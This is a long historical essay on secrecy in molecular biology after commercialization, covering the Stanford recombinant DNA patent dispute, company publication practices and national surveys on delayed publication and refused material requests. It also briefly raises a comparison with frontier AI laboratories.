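# Secrecy in Molecular Biology after Commercialization, and the Comparison with Frontier AI Laboratories

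## Openness in biology before the companies, and what counts as secrecy

Molecular biologists depend on one another for physical materials as well as published results. One of the most common is the plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply and that can carry a gene from one experiment to the next. Suppose a biologist reads a paper in which a colleague at another university put a gene into a plasmid and studied the resulting protein. She wants to repeat the experiment and then try the gene in a different kind of cell, so she writes to ask for a sample, but the colleague refuses.

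A molecular biologist may refuse to share a plasmid because he wants to finish his next two papers first, or because a company, perhaps one he holds shares in, has rights to it. From the late 1970s, when many molecular biologists founded, joined or took money from companies, observers reported such refusals, delayed papers and guarded conversations, and many blamed commerce. How much secrecy rose and how much of the rise commerce caused are separate questions, and the evidence on them comes from historians, surveys, publication records and the files of safety committees. Another question is whether secrecy prevented the people who oversee risky research from learning what they needed to know, or sometimes kept dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it. People now make similar arguments about the companies that train the most capable AI models, several of which publish less about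 their methods than they once did.

Laboratories sometimes fail to send a plasmid for reasons other than secrecy. They often lose plasmids at the back of a freezer after the student who made them leaves, according to *DNASU plasmid and PSI:Biology-Materials repositories*, which describes collections that biologists set up partly for this reason. Answering requests also takes work, though some laboratories do it without complaint. In the memoir *My lifelong dedication to bile acid research*, a biochemist recalls receiving hundreds of requests for a plasmid used to measure a gene's activity in tissue, and sending it to everyone who asked.

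### Merton's norm and the reward for priority

A scientist who refuses to share findings breaks a rule that scientists seldom write down. The American sociologist Robert Merton inferred it from what scientists praised and what made them indignant. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms: scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, hold findings in common, put the work before private interest, and suspend belief until the evidence is in. Merton called the norm of common ownership "communism", and the quotation marks are his. He argued that discoveries belong to the community because they build on the work of other scientists, past and present, and that the discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem. Boyle's law, for example, is named after Boyle, but neither he nor his heirs could control who used it.

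Secrecy is the opposite of this norm, and Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century natural philosopher who left important results unpublished. Although Cavendish gained nothing by his silence, later writers disapproved of it, and Merton took their disapproval as a sign that a real obligation existed. Their disapproval is good evidence of what scientists believed they owed one another, but very little evidence of how often they met that obligation. Merton also foresaw the conflict with commerce, since a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using a discovery. He noted that some scientists had begun to patent their work to keep it available to the public.

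If recognition is the only property a discoverer keeps, being first matters a great deal. Priority, the credit for being first, is the main reward in academic science, and it encourages both disclosure and secrecy. Scientists have to announce a discovery to claim it, but Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, point out that this encourages openness only up to a point. A paper has to contain enough to convince other scientists, but it can leave out the full data, the cell lines and the small tricks of technique, and whoever withholds those has a lead on the next discovery. The lead is worth protecting because reputation brings grants and good students, which make further discoveries more likely, and those add to the reputation. The incentive for secrecy is simpler before publication, since a rival who hears about a half-finished project may finish it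 first.

Scientists were acting on these incentives centuries before molecular biology was commercialized. Citing Merton's later work, Hong and Walsh (2008) recount in *For Money or Glory?* how Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram, which established the date of his claim without revealing the finding to his competitors. In the 1980s, the physicist Paul Chu submitted two papers on a new superconductor in which the formula named ytterbium instead of yttrium. The wrong formula leaked, some rivals followed it, and Chu corrected it only at the final proofs. He called the error an honest mistake, though others in the field said they would have understood if he had done it on purpose. Because Chu had also applied for a patent, even a deliberate error would not show whether he was protecting credit or money.

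### Sharing and hiding among biologists

The best-documented case of generosity in early genetics is the group that Thomas Hunt Morgan built around the fruit fly *Drosophila* at Columbia University from about 1910. Its members worked on one another's problems, lent their mutant flies to outside laboratories, and had few quarrels over credit. Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, attributes this to an abundance of research problems. The group bred enormous numbers of flies to map genes. This produced new mutants, and mapping those required breeding still more flies. The group had more good problems than it could ever work through, so it lost little by giving a stock away.

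On that account, the fly group is a poor guide to fields in which a lab's whole advantage is one good clone or one rare cell line. But the custom of cooperation outlasted the conditions that produced it. Kohler notes that fly geneticists were still known for cooperating almost a century later, so habit must matter as well as material conditions.

Molecular biologists in the early 1970s could be just as free with their materials. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, had an enzyme called EcoRI that cuts DNA at one particular sequence. In an interview with Gitschier, in *Wonderful Life*, he recalled that when Paul Berg of Stanford University telephoned to ask for some, he said "Sure", and a co-worker handed over enough "to last a lifetime". Two of Berg's Stanford colleagues, Janet Mertz and Ron Davis, then found that the cut ends of the DNA would rejoin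 at low temperature. Berg told Boyer about this result while Boyer's group was still working out the sequence at the cut. The laboratories shared the enzyme and the result even though they could easily have treated each other as rivals. Boyer told the story many years later, after he had become famous as a founder of the first company to exploit the technique, and he may have overstated his own generosity.

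Many experimental biologists were already wary of discussing their current research before biotechnology companies existed. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists in six fields. According to figures given by Hong and Walsh, 55% of the experimental biologists did not feel safe discussing their current research with everyone who did similar work. Hagstrom's question concerned unfinished projects, however, and biologists who kept quiet about those may still have sent enzymes from earlier work to anyone who wanted them.

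Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the late 1970s, also remembered the early molecular biologists as competitive. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) suggests that any worries they had in the laboratory were more often about staying ahead of their competitors than about the microbes they handled.

### From recombinant DNA to the companies

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. People saw its commercial possibilities early. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, proposed that bacteria carrying such DNA might manufacture human hormones. In 1972 Berg's laboratory published a method for joining the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from bacteria. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Boyer and the Stanford geneticist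 Stanley Cohen to copy animal genes inside bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that Morrow's experiment raised both the fear that bacteria able to copy any gene might spread a cancer gene and the hope that such bacteria might make drugs commercially.

Scientists voluntarily paused some recombinant DNA work in 1974. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on terms for resuming it. The NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976, with a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to review experiments. That year Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech. Many more companies followed around 1980, and larger firms signed research contracts with universities. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made it easier for universities to own and license inventions from federally funded research,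 and the number of US patents granted to universities rose from 434 in 1983 to 3,259 in 2003.

The boundary between the periods before and after commercialization is blurred. Stanford filed its patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, and Yi shows that Berg, who helped to organise the meeting, already knew of the plan to patent. A study that dates commercialization from Genentech or Bayh-Dole therefore counts some years as pre-commercial even though commercial interest had already begun. Hagstrom's survey is early enough to avoid this problem.

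Hong and Walsh note that the number of scientists seeking recognition was growing faster than the supply of prizes and good posts. Rivalry for priority may therefore have intensified in the same decades that commercial money arrived, and either could explain a rise in secrecy after 1976.

### Five forms of secrecy

Writers on the subject use "secrecy" for several kinds of conduct, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. Cohen and Walsh separate most of the following forms:

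- Silence about ongoing work: a scientist will not discuss a project until it is in print. Others may duplicate it, or spend a year on an approach that has already failed.
- Delay: a scientist has a finished result and holds it back for a time, perhaps to file a patent or to get a second paper ready. The best-known national survey counted only delays of more than six months.
- Incomplete papers: the result appears without the data, the protein structure or the details of method that a reader would need in order to build on it.
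- Refused materials: the case of the plasmid. A laboratory can also agree to a request and then attach a material transfer agreement, a contract on the terms of use, that takes months to negotiate.
- Results never published: what Cavendish did, and what a company may do with an experiment that makes its product look unsafe.

Withholding is the broader term. It covers any case in which a scientist keeps back results, data, methods or materials that another scientist asks for or would expect to see.

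The same person can be open in one of these ways and closed in another, and a single cause can increase one kind of openness while reducing another. A scientist who wants a patent may say nothing until the application is filed and then publish everything, because the patent protects the invention after disclosure. By contrast, the law protects a trade secret only while its owner keeps it secret, so a firm that relies on one has a reason never to publish it. Patents themselves matter less inside universities than one might expect. Withholding information or materials is easier than asserting a patent, and Cohen and Walsh conclude that university scientists who shut others out seldom assert one.

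Withholding is also less clearly harmful on balance than Merton's norm suggests. When fewer people have access to a finding, fewer approaches get tried, and the laboratory with the right skills for the next step may never hear of it. But a scientist who expects to keep a head start may take on a hard project that would otherwise not seem worth the trouble. Cohen and Walsh accept that this second effect could be real but say that the research gives no indication of its size. This argument for withholding looks weak for a plasmid that was made with public money and has already been described in a journal, though the prospect of follow-up papers could still have helped attract the scientist to the project.

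### Openness to the public and disclosure to overseers

In June 1971 Mertz attended a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and told the class she planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed and called Berg to object. Mertz gave up the plan. At the end of the course, according to Fredrickson, Pollack reportedly complained that scientists should not be allowed to carry out the earliest and riskiest experiments "in secret" and then announce them to everyone else at a press conference.

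Mertz had no committee to report to. Pollack learned of the hazard because Mertz, a graduate student, talked freely about unfinished work, which competition to be first discourages. If she had kept quiet for fear of a competitor, the objection would have come later or not at all.

Once formal oversight exists, public openness and disclosure to overseers can occur separately. Public openness means releasing results, methods or materials to anyone. Disclosure to overseers means giving information to a regulator, a safety committee or an outside evaluator, possibly in confidence. A company can inform an overseer without informing the public, as companies later did when they showed the RAC plans that they kept from competitors. The reverse also happens, when a university laboratory publishes its results promptly but never tells its safety committee about the experiment. Confidential disclosure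 protects a company's trade secrets and can keep a dangerous method out of print. However, it also prevents outsiders from checking the overseer's judgement, and a stranger with Pollack's knowledge never hears of the plan.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Historical accounts and interviews are most useful for establishing the order of events and people's motives. For example, they can show that Stanford filed for a patent before Asilomar, or that Berg got his enzyme by asking for it. They are less useful for judging how common such exchanges were, because historians write about laboratories that became famous and interview people who agreed to talk.

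Surveys can measure how common secrecy is, within limits. *Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002) reports a survey of 1,820 university geneticists in which 91% agreed at least somewhat that scientists should share results freely with all their peers. But 51% also agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% held both views, so asking scientists whether they believe in openness is a poor way to measure how they behave. About 30% said they had withheld results from other academic scientists before publication at least once in the previous three years. That figure is closer to a measure of behaviour, but it depends on what people remember and will admit. A single survey also can't easily show cause. If scientists who take company money withhold more, the money may have changed them,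 or companies may have picked the scientists with the most to guard.

Publication and citation records are dated, so a researcher can compare the work that followed a discovery before and after access to it changed, without relying on anyone to be candid. The records omit work that was never published, including the follow-up study that the biologist in the opening example would have done with her plasmid. Citations are also a rough measure of use, since people cite papers they have not built on and use methods without citing them.

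Minutes, applications and letters from safety oversight are the most direct evidence of what a firm told its overseers and what it asked them to keep confidential. They don't record hazards that nobody reported, though a lawsuit or a former employee may reveal these years later.

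## What historians and participants recorded in the first biotechnology companies

In 1977, when Genentech was a year old, David Martin, a microbiologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), complained that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab has tainted interpersonal relations". According to Yi, Martin was commenting on a disputed experiment with the insulin gene. *Laboratory-Industry Ties Shrink the Knowledge Base*, an opinion article published in the Los Angeles Times in April 1988, made the broader complaint that the money to be made from genetic research was making universities secretive.

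Four scholars based arguments on such complaints. Martin Kenney, a social scientist, examined contracts and professors' shareholdings. The historian Susan Wright worked mainly from archives and government records, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky counted ties to companies, and Charles Weiner, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected interviews. They offer strong evidence that companies gained influence over university biology, but weaker evidence that biologists talked and shared less as a result.

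### Shares, contracts and cell lines

Professors had consulted for industry since around 1900, usually for a fee and often for several firms, but the new biotechnology companies gave them shares. *The Ethical Dilemmas of University-Industry Collaborations* (Kenney, 1987) lists six professors who had founded such companies and whose holdings in July 1985 were worth between $1.2 million and $10 million each. Unlike a consultant on a fixed fee, a shareholder loses money if a competitor beats the company. Kenney reasoned that once many professors had ties to different companies, any conversation about results could help a rival firm.

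In 1981 the German chemical manufacturer Hoechst agreed to pay $70 million over ten years to Massachusetts General Hospital, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School, for a new department of molecular biology. The contract excluded outside funding that might weaken Hoechst's rights to the results. Scientists in the department could consult for non-profit organisations only if this did not interfere with their work for Hoechst, and they had to prepare special reports and seminars for the company. In most of the similar agreements that Kenney lists, the company could read papers before publication and delay them while it applied for patents. We cannot infer from these clauses how often companies delayed papers or for how long.

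Kenney's best evidence that customs changed concerns cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely. Young researchers who moved to another university used to take along the lines they had worked with, and nobody objected. By the early 1980s universities were stopping this because a cell line might be worth a lot of money. The University of California sued the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, alleging that it had secretly misappropriated a line that produced interferon, a protein that cells make in response to viruses. Recipients of biological materials now signed forms acknowledging the owner's commercial rights.

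Kenney's evidence about conversation among scientists comes from other people's reports. He cites statements that university scientists at conferences were increasingly declining to answer questions for proprietary reasons, and that information had stopped flowing freely within some departments. These statements may well be accurate, but he gives no figures. He also concedes that secrecy and jealousy already existed in universities, though he believes most scientists largely lived up to Merton's norms.

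Universities also showed some resistance to commercialization. In 1980 Harvard proposed starting a company based on the research of Mark Ptashne, one of its biologists. Students, faculty, alumni and the press objected almost unanimously, and in 1981 Harvard's president, Derek Bok, concluded that the university should not go into business with its own professors.

The effects of commerce are also hard to separate from those of the conditions that made it attractive. In *Biotechnology Industry's Movers and Shakers*, a review of Kenney's 1986 book on the industry, Davies identifies two pressures on university scientists, the need for research support and the realisation that molecular biology could make money. The need for support could have made biologists more guarded even without any companies, since rivals are a greater threat when grants are scarce.

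### Wright, Krimsky and Weiner

*Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994) covers 1972 to 1982 in the United States and Britain. Wright used archives, government records, and interviews with executives, politicians, scientists and trade unionists. Most of the book is about regulation, but one chapter follows recombinant DNA research from the first experiments to what she calls a "new commercial ethos".

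Wright made the case about secrecy more directly in a later article with David Wallace, *Varieties of Secrets and Secret Varieties*. They describe a field that began in universities with strong norms of openness, and whose leading academic laboratories then formed ties with companies. They also attribute biologists' secrecy partly to the US Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, which gave them something new to own by allowing patents on living organisms, and to limits on what the public could learn about altered organisms under government control.

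Krimsky worried about the independence of scientists as well as the exchange of results. *Commercial Imbroglios* (Owen-Smith 2004) summarises Krimsky's view that private gain and a culture of secrecy threaten to deprive a democratic society of independent experts who can criticise the powerful. If Krimsky is right, a biologist who shares every plasmid may still keep quiet about a company's risky product. In 1991 Krimsky and two colleagues published a quantitative study of the ties between academic biologists and biotechnology companies. Such a study can show how many biologists had a commercial reason to withhold information, but not how many did.

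Weiner directed an oral history programme at MIT that recorded scientists during the controversy over recombinant DNA. Mertz, for example, gave an interview in March 1977, less than six years after she abandoned her SV40 experiment. Weiner and other critics later argued that the scientists at Asilomar had treated recombinant DNA as a technical safety problem and left out its wider social implications. One participant later regretted that the meeting had done little about the effect of big business on universities. But Yi shows from the letters of the people involved that commerce was already causing trouble among them.

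### The quarrel over the Stanford patent

In March 1973 Cohen and Boyer showed that a plasmid they had assembled from pieces of bacterial DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*. No one had yet proposed a patent, but Cohen wanted to keep the result private until their paper appeared. In an interview quoted in *How to Share “A Really Good Secret”* (Nelson 2016), Boyer recalled that he wanted feedback from other scientists, and he announced the result at a scientific conference in June. Some scientists there were alarmed, and the meeting's two chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel on the hazards. Their letter led to the Asilomar conference. The paper came out in November, so if Boyer had waited as Cohen wished, the warning might have come about five months later.

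Berg did not know that his student Morrow was copying frog DNA in bacteria with Boyer and Cohen until they had finished the experiment, in October 1973. He was upset because his group lost the credit for being first to clone a gene. No company was involved here either.

In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported on the frog experiment and suggested that bacteria might one day produce insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Stanford filed the application that November in the names of Cohen and Boyer alone. Stanford's attorney, Bertram Rowland, asked their co-authors on the papers to sign away any claim to be inventors. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused.

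On 23 January 1975 Morrow wrote to Cohen and Boyer to ask why he was not a co-inventor and how they could patent work that the NIH had largely paid for. He asked for a copy of the application and insisted that the patent not restrict other scientists' work on recombinant DNA. In February Helling told Rowland that even the narrowest list of inventors had to include Helling himself, Morrow, Davis and Mertz. Later that month Helling raised the matter with Cohen at Asilomar. By Helling's account, Cohen "refused to discuss the matter with me in any way".

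Few of the scientists debating safety rules at Asilomar knew about the patent application, which named Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Berg knew, and he worried that publicity might derail the discussion of safety. Cohen and Boyer had both signed the public letter of July 1974 that asked scientists to pause some of this research, so it would have been awkward to reveal that Stanford was meanwhile trying to patent the technique. By June 1976 the news was out. Someone asked about the patent at a symposium at MIT, and some scientists accused Cohen of trying to control research on DNA cloning. He replied that Stanford would require companies that licensed the technique to follow the NIH's safety guidelines.

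Stanford's application did not delay publication of the research. The three papers behind it had all appeared by May 1974, and US law let inventors apply up to a year after publication. Cohen was silent about who would own the technique. That differs from withholding results or materials, though people setting safety rules might reasonably want to know about ownership. The account of his refusal comes from Helling's 1983 letter to Rowland. Helling was not a neutral witness, because he thought Stanford had wrongly left him off the patent. Cohen maintained that the university had initiated the application and that he would not profit personally.

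### Publishing from inside a company

Genentech let its scientists publish once it had filed for a patent, although Kenney believed that industry necessarily operates by secrecy. In December 1977, less than two years after the company's founding, its scientists announced that they had used bacteria to make the human hormone somatostatin, and they published the method in *Science*. Genentech later ranked among the most visible organisations in molecular biology by counts of papers and citations.

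Companies had commercial reasons to be this open. Ron Cape, who co-founded the biotechnology company Cetus, recalled in 2006 that it told recruits about scientists who had left universities for biotechnology companies and returned a few years later to equally prestigious academic posts. They could get such posts only if they had kept up their reputations, and Cape thought every company knew how much recruits valued the freedom to exchange ideas with scientists elsewhere. Cape was describing a recruiting pitch long afterwards, but recruits could check it against the careers of people they knew. Papers also impressed investors and attracted collaborators, and a company might publish a finding to stop a competitor from patenting it.

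Most countries, unlike the United States, refused to patent anything already published, so a company that wanted both a paper and a patent filed the patent application before publishing. Charles Weissmann, a Zurich molecular biologist who helped found Genentech's competitor Biogen in 1978, recalled that an application typically took two to three months to prepare. A scientist in a close race can lose priority by waiting even three months, though the best-known survey would not have counted so short a delay.

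Company scientists could publish their results and still leave out the most valuable information. Herbert Heyneker, a scientist at Genentech, recalled in 2004 that he and his colleagues had presented a new protein at a meeting attended by a competitor from Abbott Laboratories. They described the molecule's structure and said that its protein sequence matched the gene's DNA sequence, but they did not show the DNA sequence because it was "too proprietary". The audience heard a real result, "a nice story" in Heyneker's words, but Genentech withheld the information most useful to anyone trying to clone the same gene.

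Heyneker could also be generous. He once spent almost two weeks in Weissmann's laboratory in Zurich, teaching its members to carry out recombinant DNA reactions and analyse the results. These methods are hard to learn from a paper, so the visit may have helped the laboratory more than several publications would have.

Cetus faced a harder decision over the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for making enormous numbers of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, because it had commercial reasons both to publish and to wait. Kary Mullis, who worked there, had the idea in 1983, and Cetus scientists first described it in print in 1985. Tom White, a senior director of research, later explained that the timing was difficult because Cetus was negotiating with a possible partner that might want to delay or prevent publication. Meanwhile, many scientists were starting to use PCR and might make it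 public through their work. White also feared that Mullis would discuss it with outsiders who might publish first. Another Cetus scientist, Stephen Scharf, remembered pressure to publish, because the company wanted both a patent application and a publication in place before it sold a product.

These recollections come from Nelson's study of how scientists handle the tension between sharing and secrecy. Nelson chose two techniques from biotechnology, recombinant DNA and PCR, and two from digital audio. In each field one technique came from a university and the other from a company. He conducted 46 interviews and drew on 58 oral histories that other people had recorded, then coded every passage in which a scientist described sharing knowledge or holding it back. He found four main tactics:

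- Trust: a scientist tells someone who would not want to damage the relationship.
- Strategic withholding: a scientist presents part of the work and keeps back the rest, as Heyneker did.
- Delay: a scientist shares the knowledge later.
- Patenting: a scientist obtains legal protection for the knowledge.

Trust worked for private conversations and for training at the bench, but it gave little protection at a conference or in a journal, where scientists could not know who would use what they disclosed. Nelson found that scientists at companies and universities relied on trust in much the same way. Whether scientists worried about money, priority or both also depended little on where they worked. White, who worked at a company, feared that someone else would publish PCR first. Arthur Kornberg, who had headed Stanford's biochemistry department, described the same fear at a university. If a scientist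 told people the right acidity, temperature and source of material for a reaction, he said, half a dozen others could repeat the work and one might publish first. A music professor worried about a patent, because a seminar with one outsider in the room might count as public disclosure.

Nelson warns that his interviews can't reliably measure how often scientists used each tactic, but they make it hard to argue that companies were secretive and universities were open.

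### Commercial work before 1976

The claim that commerce made biologists more secretive assumes that they were more open before. The National Academies' *Biotechnology* (1996) calls the idea that universities are inherently open a "partial myth", and Kenney's history of university research gives that view some support. In 1927 MIT's Research Laboratory of Applied Chemistry did $172,000 of contract research, and companies were already suppressing the publication of some university results.

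That laboratory did chemistry, but biologists had commercial ties too. Louis Pasteur took out patents in the nineteenth century. In the 1930s James Bonner, a biochemist at the California Institute of Technology, did contract research on plant hormones. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argues that Bonner's project anticipated the biotechnology industry, including its hype and how the prospect of large profits came to dominate basic research. In the 1940s George Beadle's experiments on mutant moulds led to a test for vitamins and amino acids, and food and drug companies helped pay for research on it.

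Molecular biology had fewer commercial connections than chemistry or plant physiology. It grew from the late 1930s as scientists applied physical chemistry to the genetics of microbes, with money from foundations and later from governments, though Beadle's test was an exception. The scale of business activity after 1976 was new to the field, and so was giving professors large holdings in young companies. The earlier cases show that biologists had dealings with business before Genentech, but they don't show whether Bonner or Beadle answered colleagues' letters more freely than their successors did.

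### Memory, selection and the missing baseline

Interviewees forget things, and they know how the story turned out. Heyneker remembered that his visit to Zurich had gone well but not what project he had worked on there. Successful scientists may exaggerate their openness, as Boyer may have done, and those who did not get credit may remember more concealment than there was. The letters of Morrow and Helling from early 1975 are better evidence than any later recollections would be, because both men wrote them before anyone knew what the patent would be worth. Nelson partly guarded against these problems by using oral histories recorded as early as 1982, with questions he had not helped write. He also interviewed graduate students and technicians, whom the existing collections had largely left out.

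Kenney's choice of cases probably makes secrecy look more common than it was, and Nelson's probably makes sharing look more common. Kenney says he picked cases that would show the conflict between business and academic ethics starkly, so departments where company money caused no trouble had little chance of appearing. Nelson picked techniques that had transformed their fields, which thousands of people had therefore learned to use. His sample could not have included a promising method that a company kept secret and that was lost when the project ended.

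Neither man measured how open molecular biologists had been before 1976. Hagstrom's 1966 survey suggests that many experimental biologists were already guarded about unfinished work, but the historians have no comparable figure from the company years. Their evidence clearly shows that companies gave biologists new reasons to withhold information and that some biologists acted on them. It does not establish that total secrecy rose, or by how much.

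The interviews are most useful for studying secrecy inside companies, much of which a survey of refused requests and long delays would miss. By his own account, Heyneker left the sequence out of a presentation that a competitor attended. A scientist in his position could answer such a survey truthfully by saying that he had presented his result promptly and refused nobody, because no one in the audience had asked for the sequence.

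## National surveys of delayed publication and refused requests

Most of the percentages quoted about secrecy in biology come from one group of researchers in Boston. David Blumenthal, a physician who studied health policy, and his colleagues began surveying biotechnology companies and university scientists in the mid-1980s. Eric Campbell later led many of the surveys. He worked at Massachusetts General Hospital, which had signed the contract with Hoechst. By 2013 the group had surveyed company executives, professors, students and the university officials who license inventions. In the later surveys they usually asked what people had done, or what had happened to them, in the previous three years.

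### Company money and trade secrets in the 1980s

The group first surveyed 106 biotechnology companies, in 1984. The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter for the drug industry, reported that 41% of the firms with university research relationships had obtained at least one trade secret from the work they paid for. Those firms had a reason never to publish what they had obtained. The figure doesn't show how many trade secrets each firm had. In *Industrial support of university research in biotechnology* (1986), the group suggested that the risk to open communication might be greater in relationships with small firms. That would make sense if a small company had only one promising product and more to lose from a leak.

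*University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues, 1986) surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 major American universities and compared biotechnology researchers with and without company funding. Those with company funding were much more likely to report that their work had resulted in trade secrets and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. They also published at higher rates, patented more often, did more administrative and professional work, and earned more.

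The scientists with more trade secrets also published more. This is possible because a laboratory can publish fifteen papers and still withhold the one result its sponsor wants, and a count of papers will not reveal the omission. Blumenthal and colleagues warned that their data did not show that company money caused any of these differences. Companies may have picked laboratories that were already productive.

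Company funding was associated with more publications among professors but fewer among students. Campbell, Koski and Blumenthal (2004), in *The Triple Helix*, describe a 1985 survey of 693 advanced trainees at six universities. Among those whose advisers had company support, 34% felt constrained in discussing their results with other scientists. Trainees whose own projects had company support reported an average of 2.62 publications, compared with 3.67 for trainees without it. Students could be more affected than professors because a professor whose sponsor holds up one paper usually has other projects to publish from, while a student may have only one. But trainees on company projects may also have differed in other ways, such as doing more applied work.

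### Contracts that let sponsors delay or suppress results

In 1994 the group surveyed senior executives at 306 life science companies. More than 90% of the companies had some relationship with universities. The most common was hiring professors as consultants (88%), while 59% paid for university research and 7% said that professors held significant shares in the company. Together the companies spent over $340 million on more than 1,500 university projects.

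Campbell and Bendavid (2003), in *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences*, report that over 80% of the companies paying for university research said their agreements sometimes required academics to keep results secret before a patent filing. An executive could truthfully give this answer whether the company required secrecy once or in every contract.

According to Campbell and colleagues, most research agreements allowed the sponsor 30 to 90 days to review results before the scientist submitted a paper. But when the NIH reviewed a set of academic-industry relationships, it found that 20% allowed the company to delay publication for more than six months.

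Some sponsors wanted to stop a paper altogether. Clinical research at UCSF showed that Synthroid, a brand of thyroid hormone sold by Boots Pharmaceuticals, worked no better than cheaper generic versions. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* recounts how the company tried to prevent publication. After a similar case in Toronto, the University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals banned contract clauses that let sponsors "suppress or otherwise censor research results". The power to censor is more serious than the power to delay, because readers may never realise that a deleted result is missing.

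Universities could refuse such terms, but not all of them did. In autumn 2001 Campbell and Bendavid surveyed the senior technology transfer officer, the official in charge of patents and licences, at each of the 100 universities with the most NIH funding. Of the 79 who replied, 72% reported a formal policy prohibiting research that could not be published without the sponsor's consent. Only 47% reported a policy against agreements that delayed publication for longer than it took to file a patent. Nearly all the officers whose universities had these policies said they enforced them strictly, though they were partly assessing their own work.

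A separate analysis of conflict-of-interest policies at the 100 universities that received the most NIH money in 1998 found that just 12% set a specific limit on how long publication could be delayed. The two studies may not conflict, because a university can set its limit in its rules on research contracts rather than in its rules on conflicts of interest. *Industry-University Collaborations* reports that most American and Canadian research universities eventually adopted written policies that permit only limited delays, usually of less than six months.

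The officers also had their own reasons to ask scientists to delay publication. Half reported that their university had lost a commercial partner at least once in the past year because researchers had published, and 94% said their university had lost a foreign patent because of prior publication. Thirteen per cent reported a lawsuit over a publication. Nonetheless, all but one agreed that academics should share freely with one another after publication. Almost half had spent more than five years doing research themselves.

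In the same survey, 46% of officers said that sponsors' restrictions had also prevented them, at least once in the past year, from reaching a material transfer agreement with another academic institution. A biologist who asked for a plasmid then does not get it, even if the scientist who made it was happy to send it, and she might reasonably blame him for the refusal.

### Delays of more than six months, 1994–95

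The best-known survey of delay is by Blumenthal, Campbell and colleagues, who began mailing questionnaires in October 1994 to life science faculty at the 50 universities with the most NIH funding. They received 2,167 replies, a response rate of 64%, and published the results on withholding in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) in 1997. Of the respondents, 19.8% reported that publication of their results had been delayed by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and about 9% admitted having refused to share results with another university scientist.

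The paper that reported the 19.8% figure concluded that withholding was not widespread among life scientists, though it was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty. Critics of commercial ties often cite the figure as proof of a serious problem, but publication rates support the paper's conclusion. Faculty in the same round of surveys published about ten papers in three years without industry funding and about fifteen with it, so a scientist could be counted in the 19.8% after delaying one paper and publishing nine or more on time.

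However, the six-month threshold leaves out most of the delays that contracts and patents would ordinarily cause. A sponsor might take its full 90 days to review a result and then spend three months, the upper end of Weissmann's estimate, preparing a patent application. The scientist would have waited about six months and could still have answered no to the survey question.

*Industry-University Collaborations* reports that 28% of those who had delayed publication, or about one in eighteen of all respondents, had done so at least partly to slow the spread of undesired results. The researchers meant this category to include sponsors who held back unwelcome findings, as in the Synthroid case, and scientists who censored themselves. For anyone concerned with risk, these are the most troubling delays in the survey, because an undesired result may show that a product is unsafe or does not work,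 and because the people delaying it may never intend to publish it, unlike scientists waiting for a patent.

Commercial involvement was associated with delayed publication, but scientists with industry funding differed from their colleagues in many other ways. In the 1994–95 survey, 42% of them had applied for a patent, compared with 24% of scientists without industry funding, and 14.3% reported a start-up company, compared with 6%. A funded scientist might have delayed a paper because of the sponsor's contract, their own patent, or the competition that promising results tend to attract.

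In the same years, companies also gave research gifts to 43% of life science faculty at the 50 universities, and biological materials to 24%. Any estimate of how commerce affected access has to weigh these gifts against the refusals, but the surveys do not measure the two in a common unit.

### Refused requests in the survey of 2000

In 2000 Campbell and his colleagues surveyed 2,893 scientists about refused requests, at the 100 universities with the most NIH funding, and 1,849 (64%) replied. The respondents included 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics*.

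The main paper appeared in JAMA in January 2002. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials connected with published work, 47% had been refused at least once in three years. Colleagues had refused 10% of all such requests. 28% of geneticists said that, as a result, they had been unable to confirm published research. HealthDay's *Selfish Science* (2002) adds that 24% had to delay a publication of their own and 21% abandoned a line of research, a loss that is easy to overlook because it produces no paper.

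Only 12% of geneticists admitted that they had refused a request themselves. Among geneticists who had deliberately withheld something about their published work, 80% said it took too much effort to produce what the other scientist wanted, 64% said they were protecting the ability of a student or junior colleague to publish, and 53% said they were protecting their own. Respondents could give several reasons, and they may have been more willing to mention effort than rivalry. Still, some requests do take days of work. A technician may have to grow cells or breed mice for someone in another state, and the laboratory gets little in return.

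Scientists were more likely to refuse a request if they received many requests or were involved in commercial activities. Campbell told HealthDay that industry funding was linked to delays in publication but not to refusing other faculty. This difference is plausible because a sponsor's contract normally contains a clause about when the scientist may publish, whereas a scientist who has patented a gene or started a company has a direct stake in who gets the materials.

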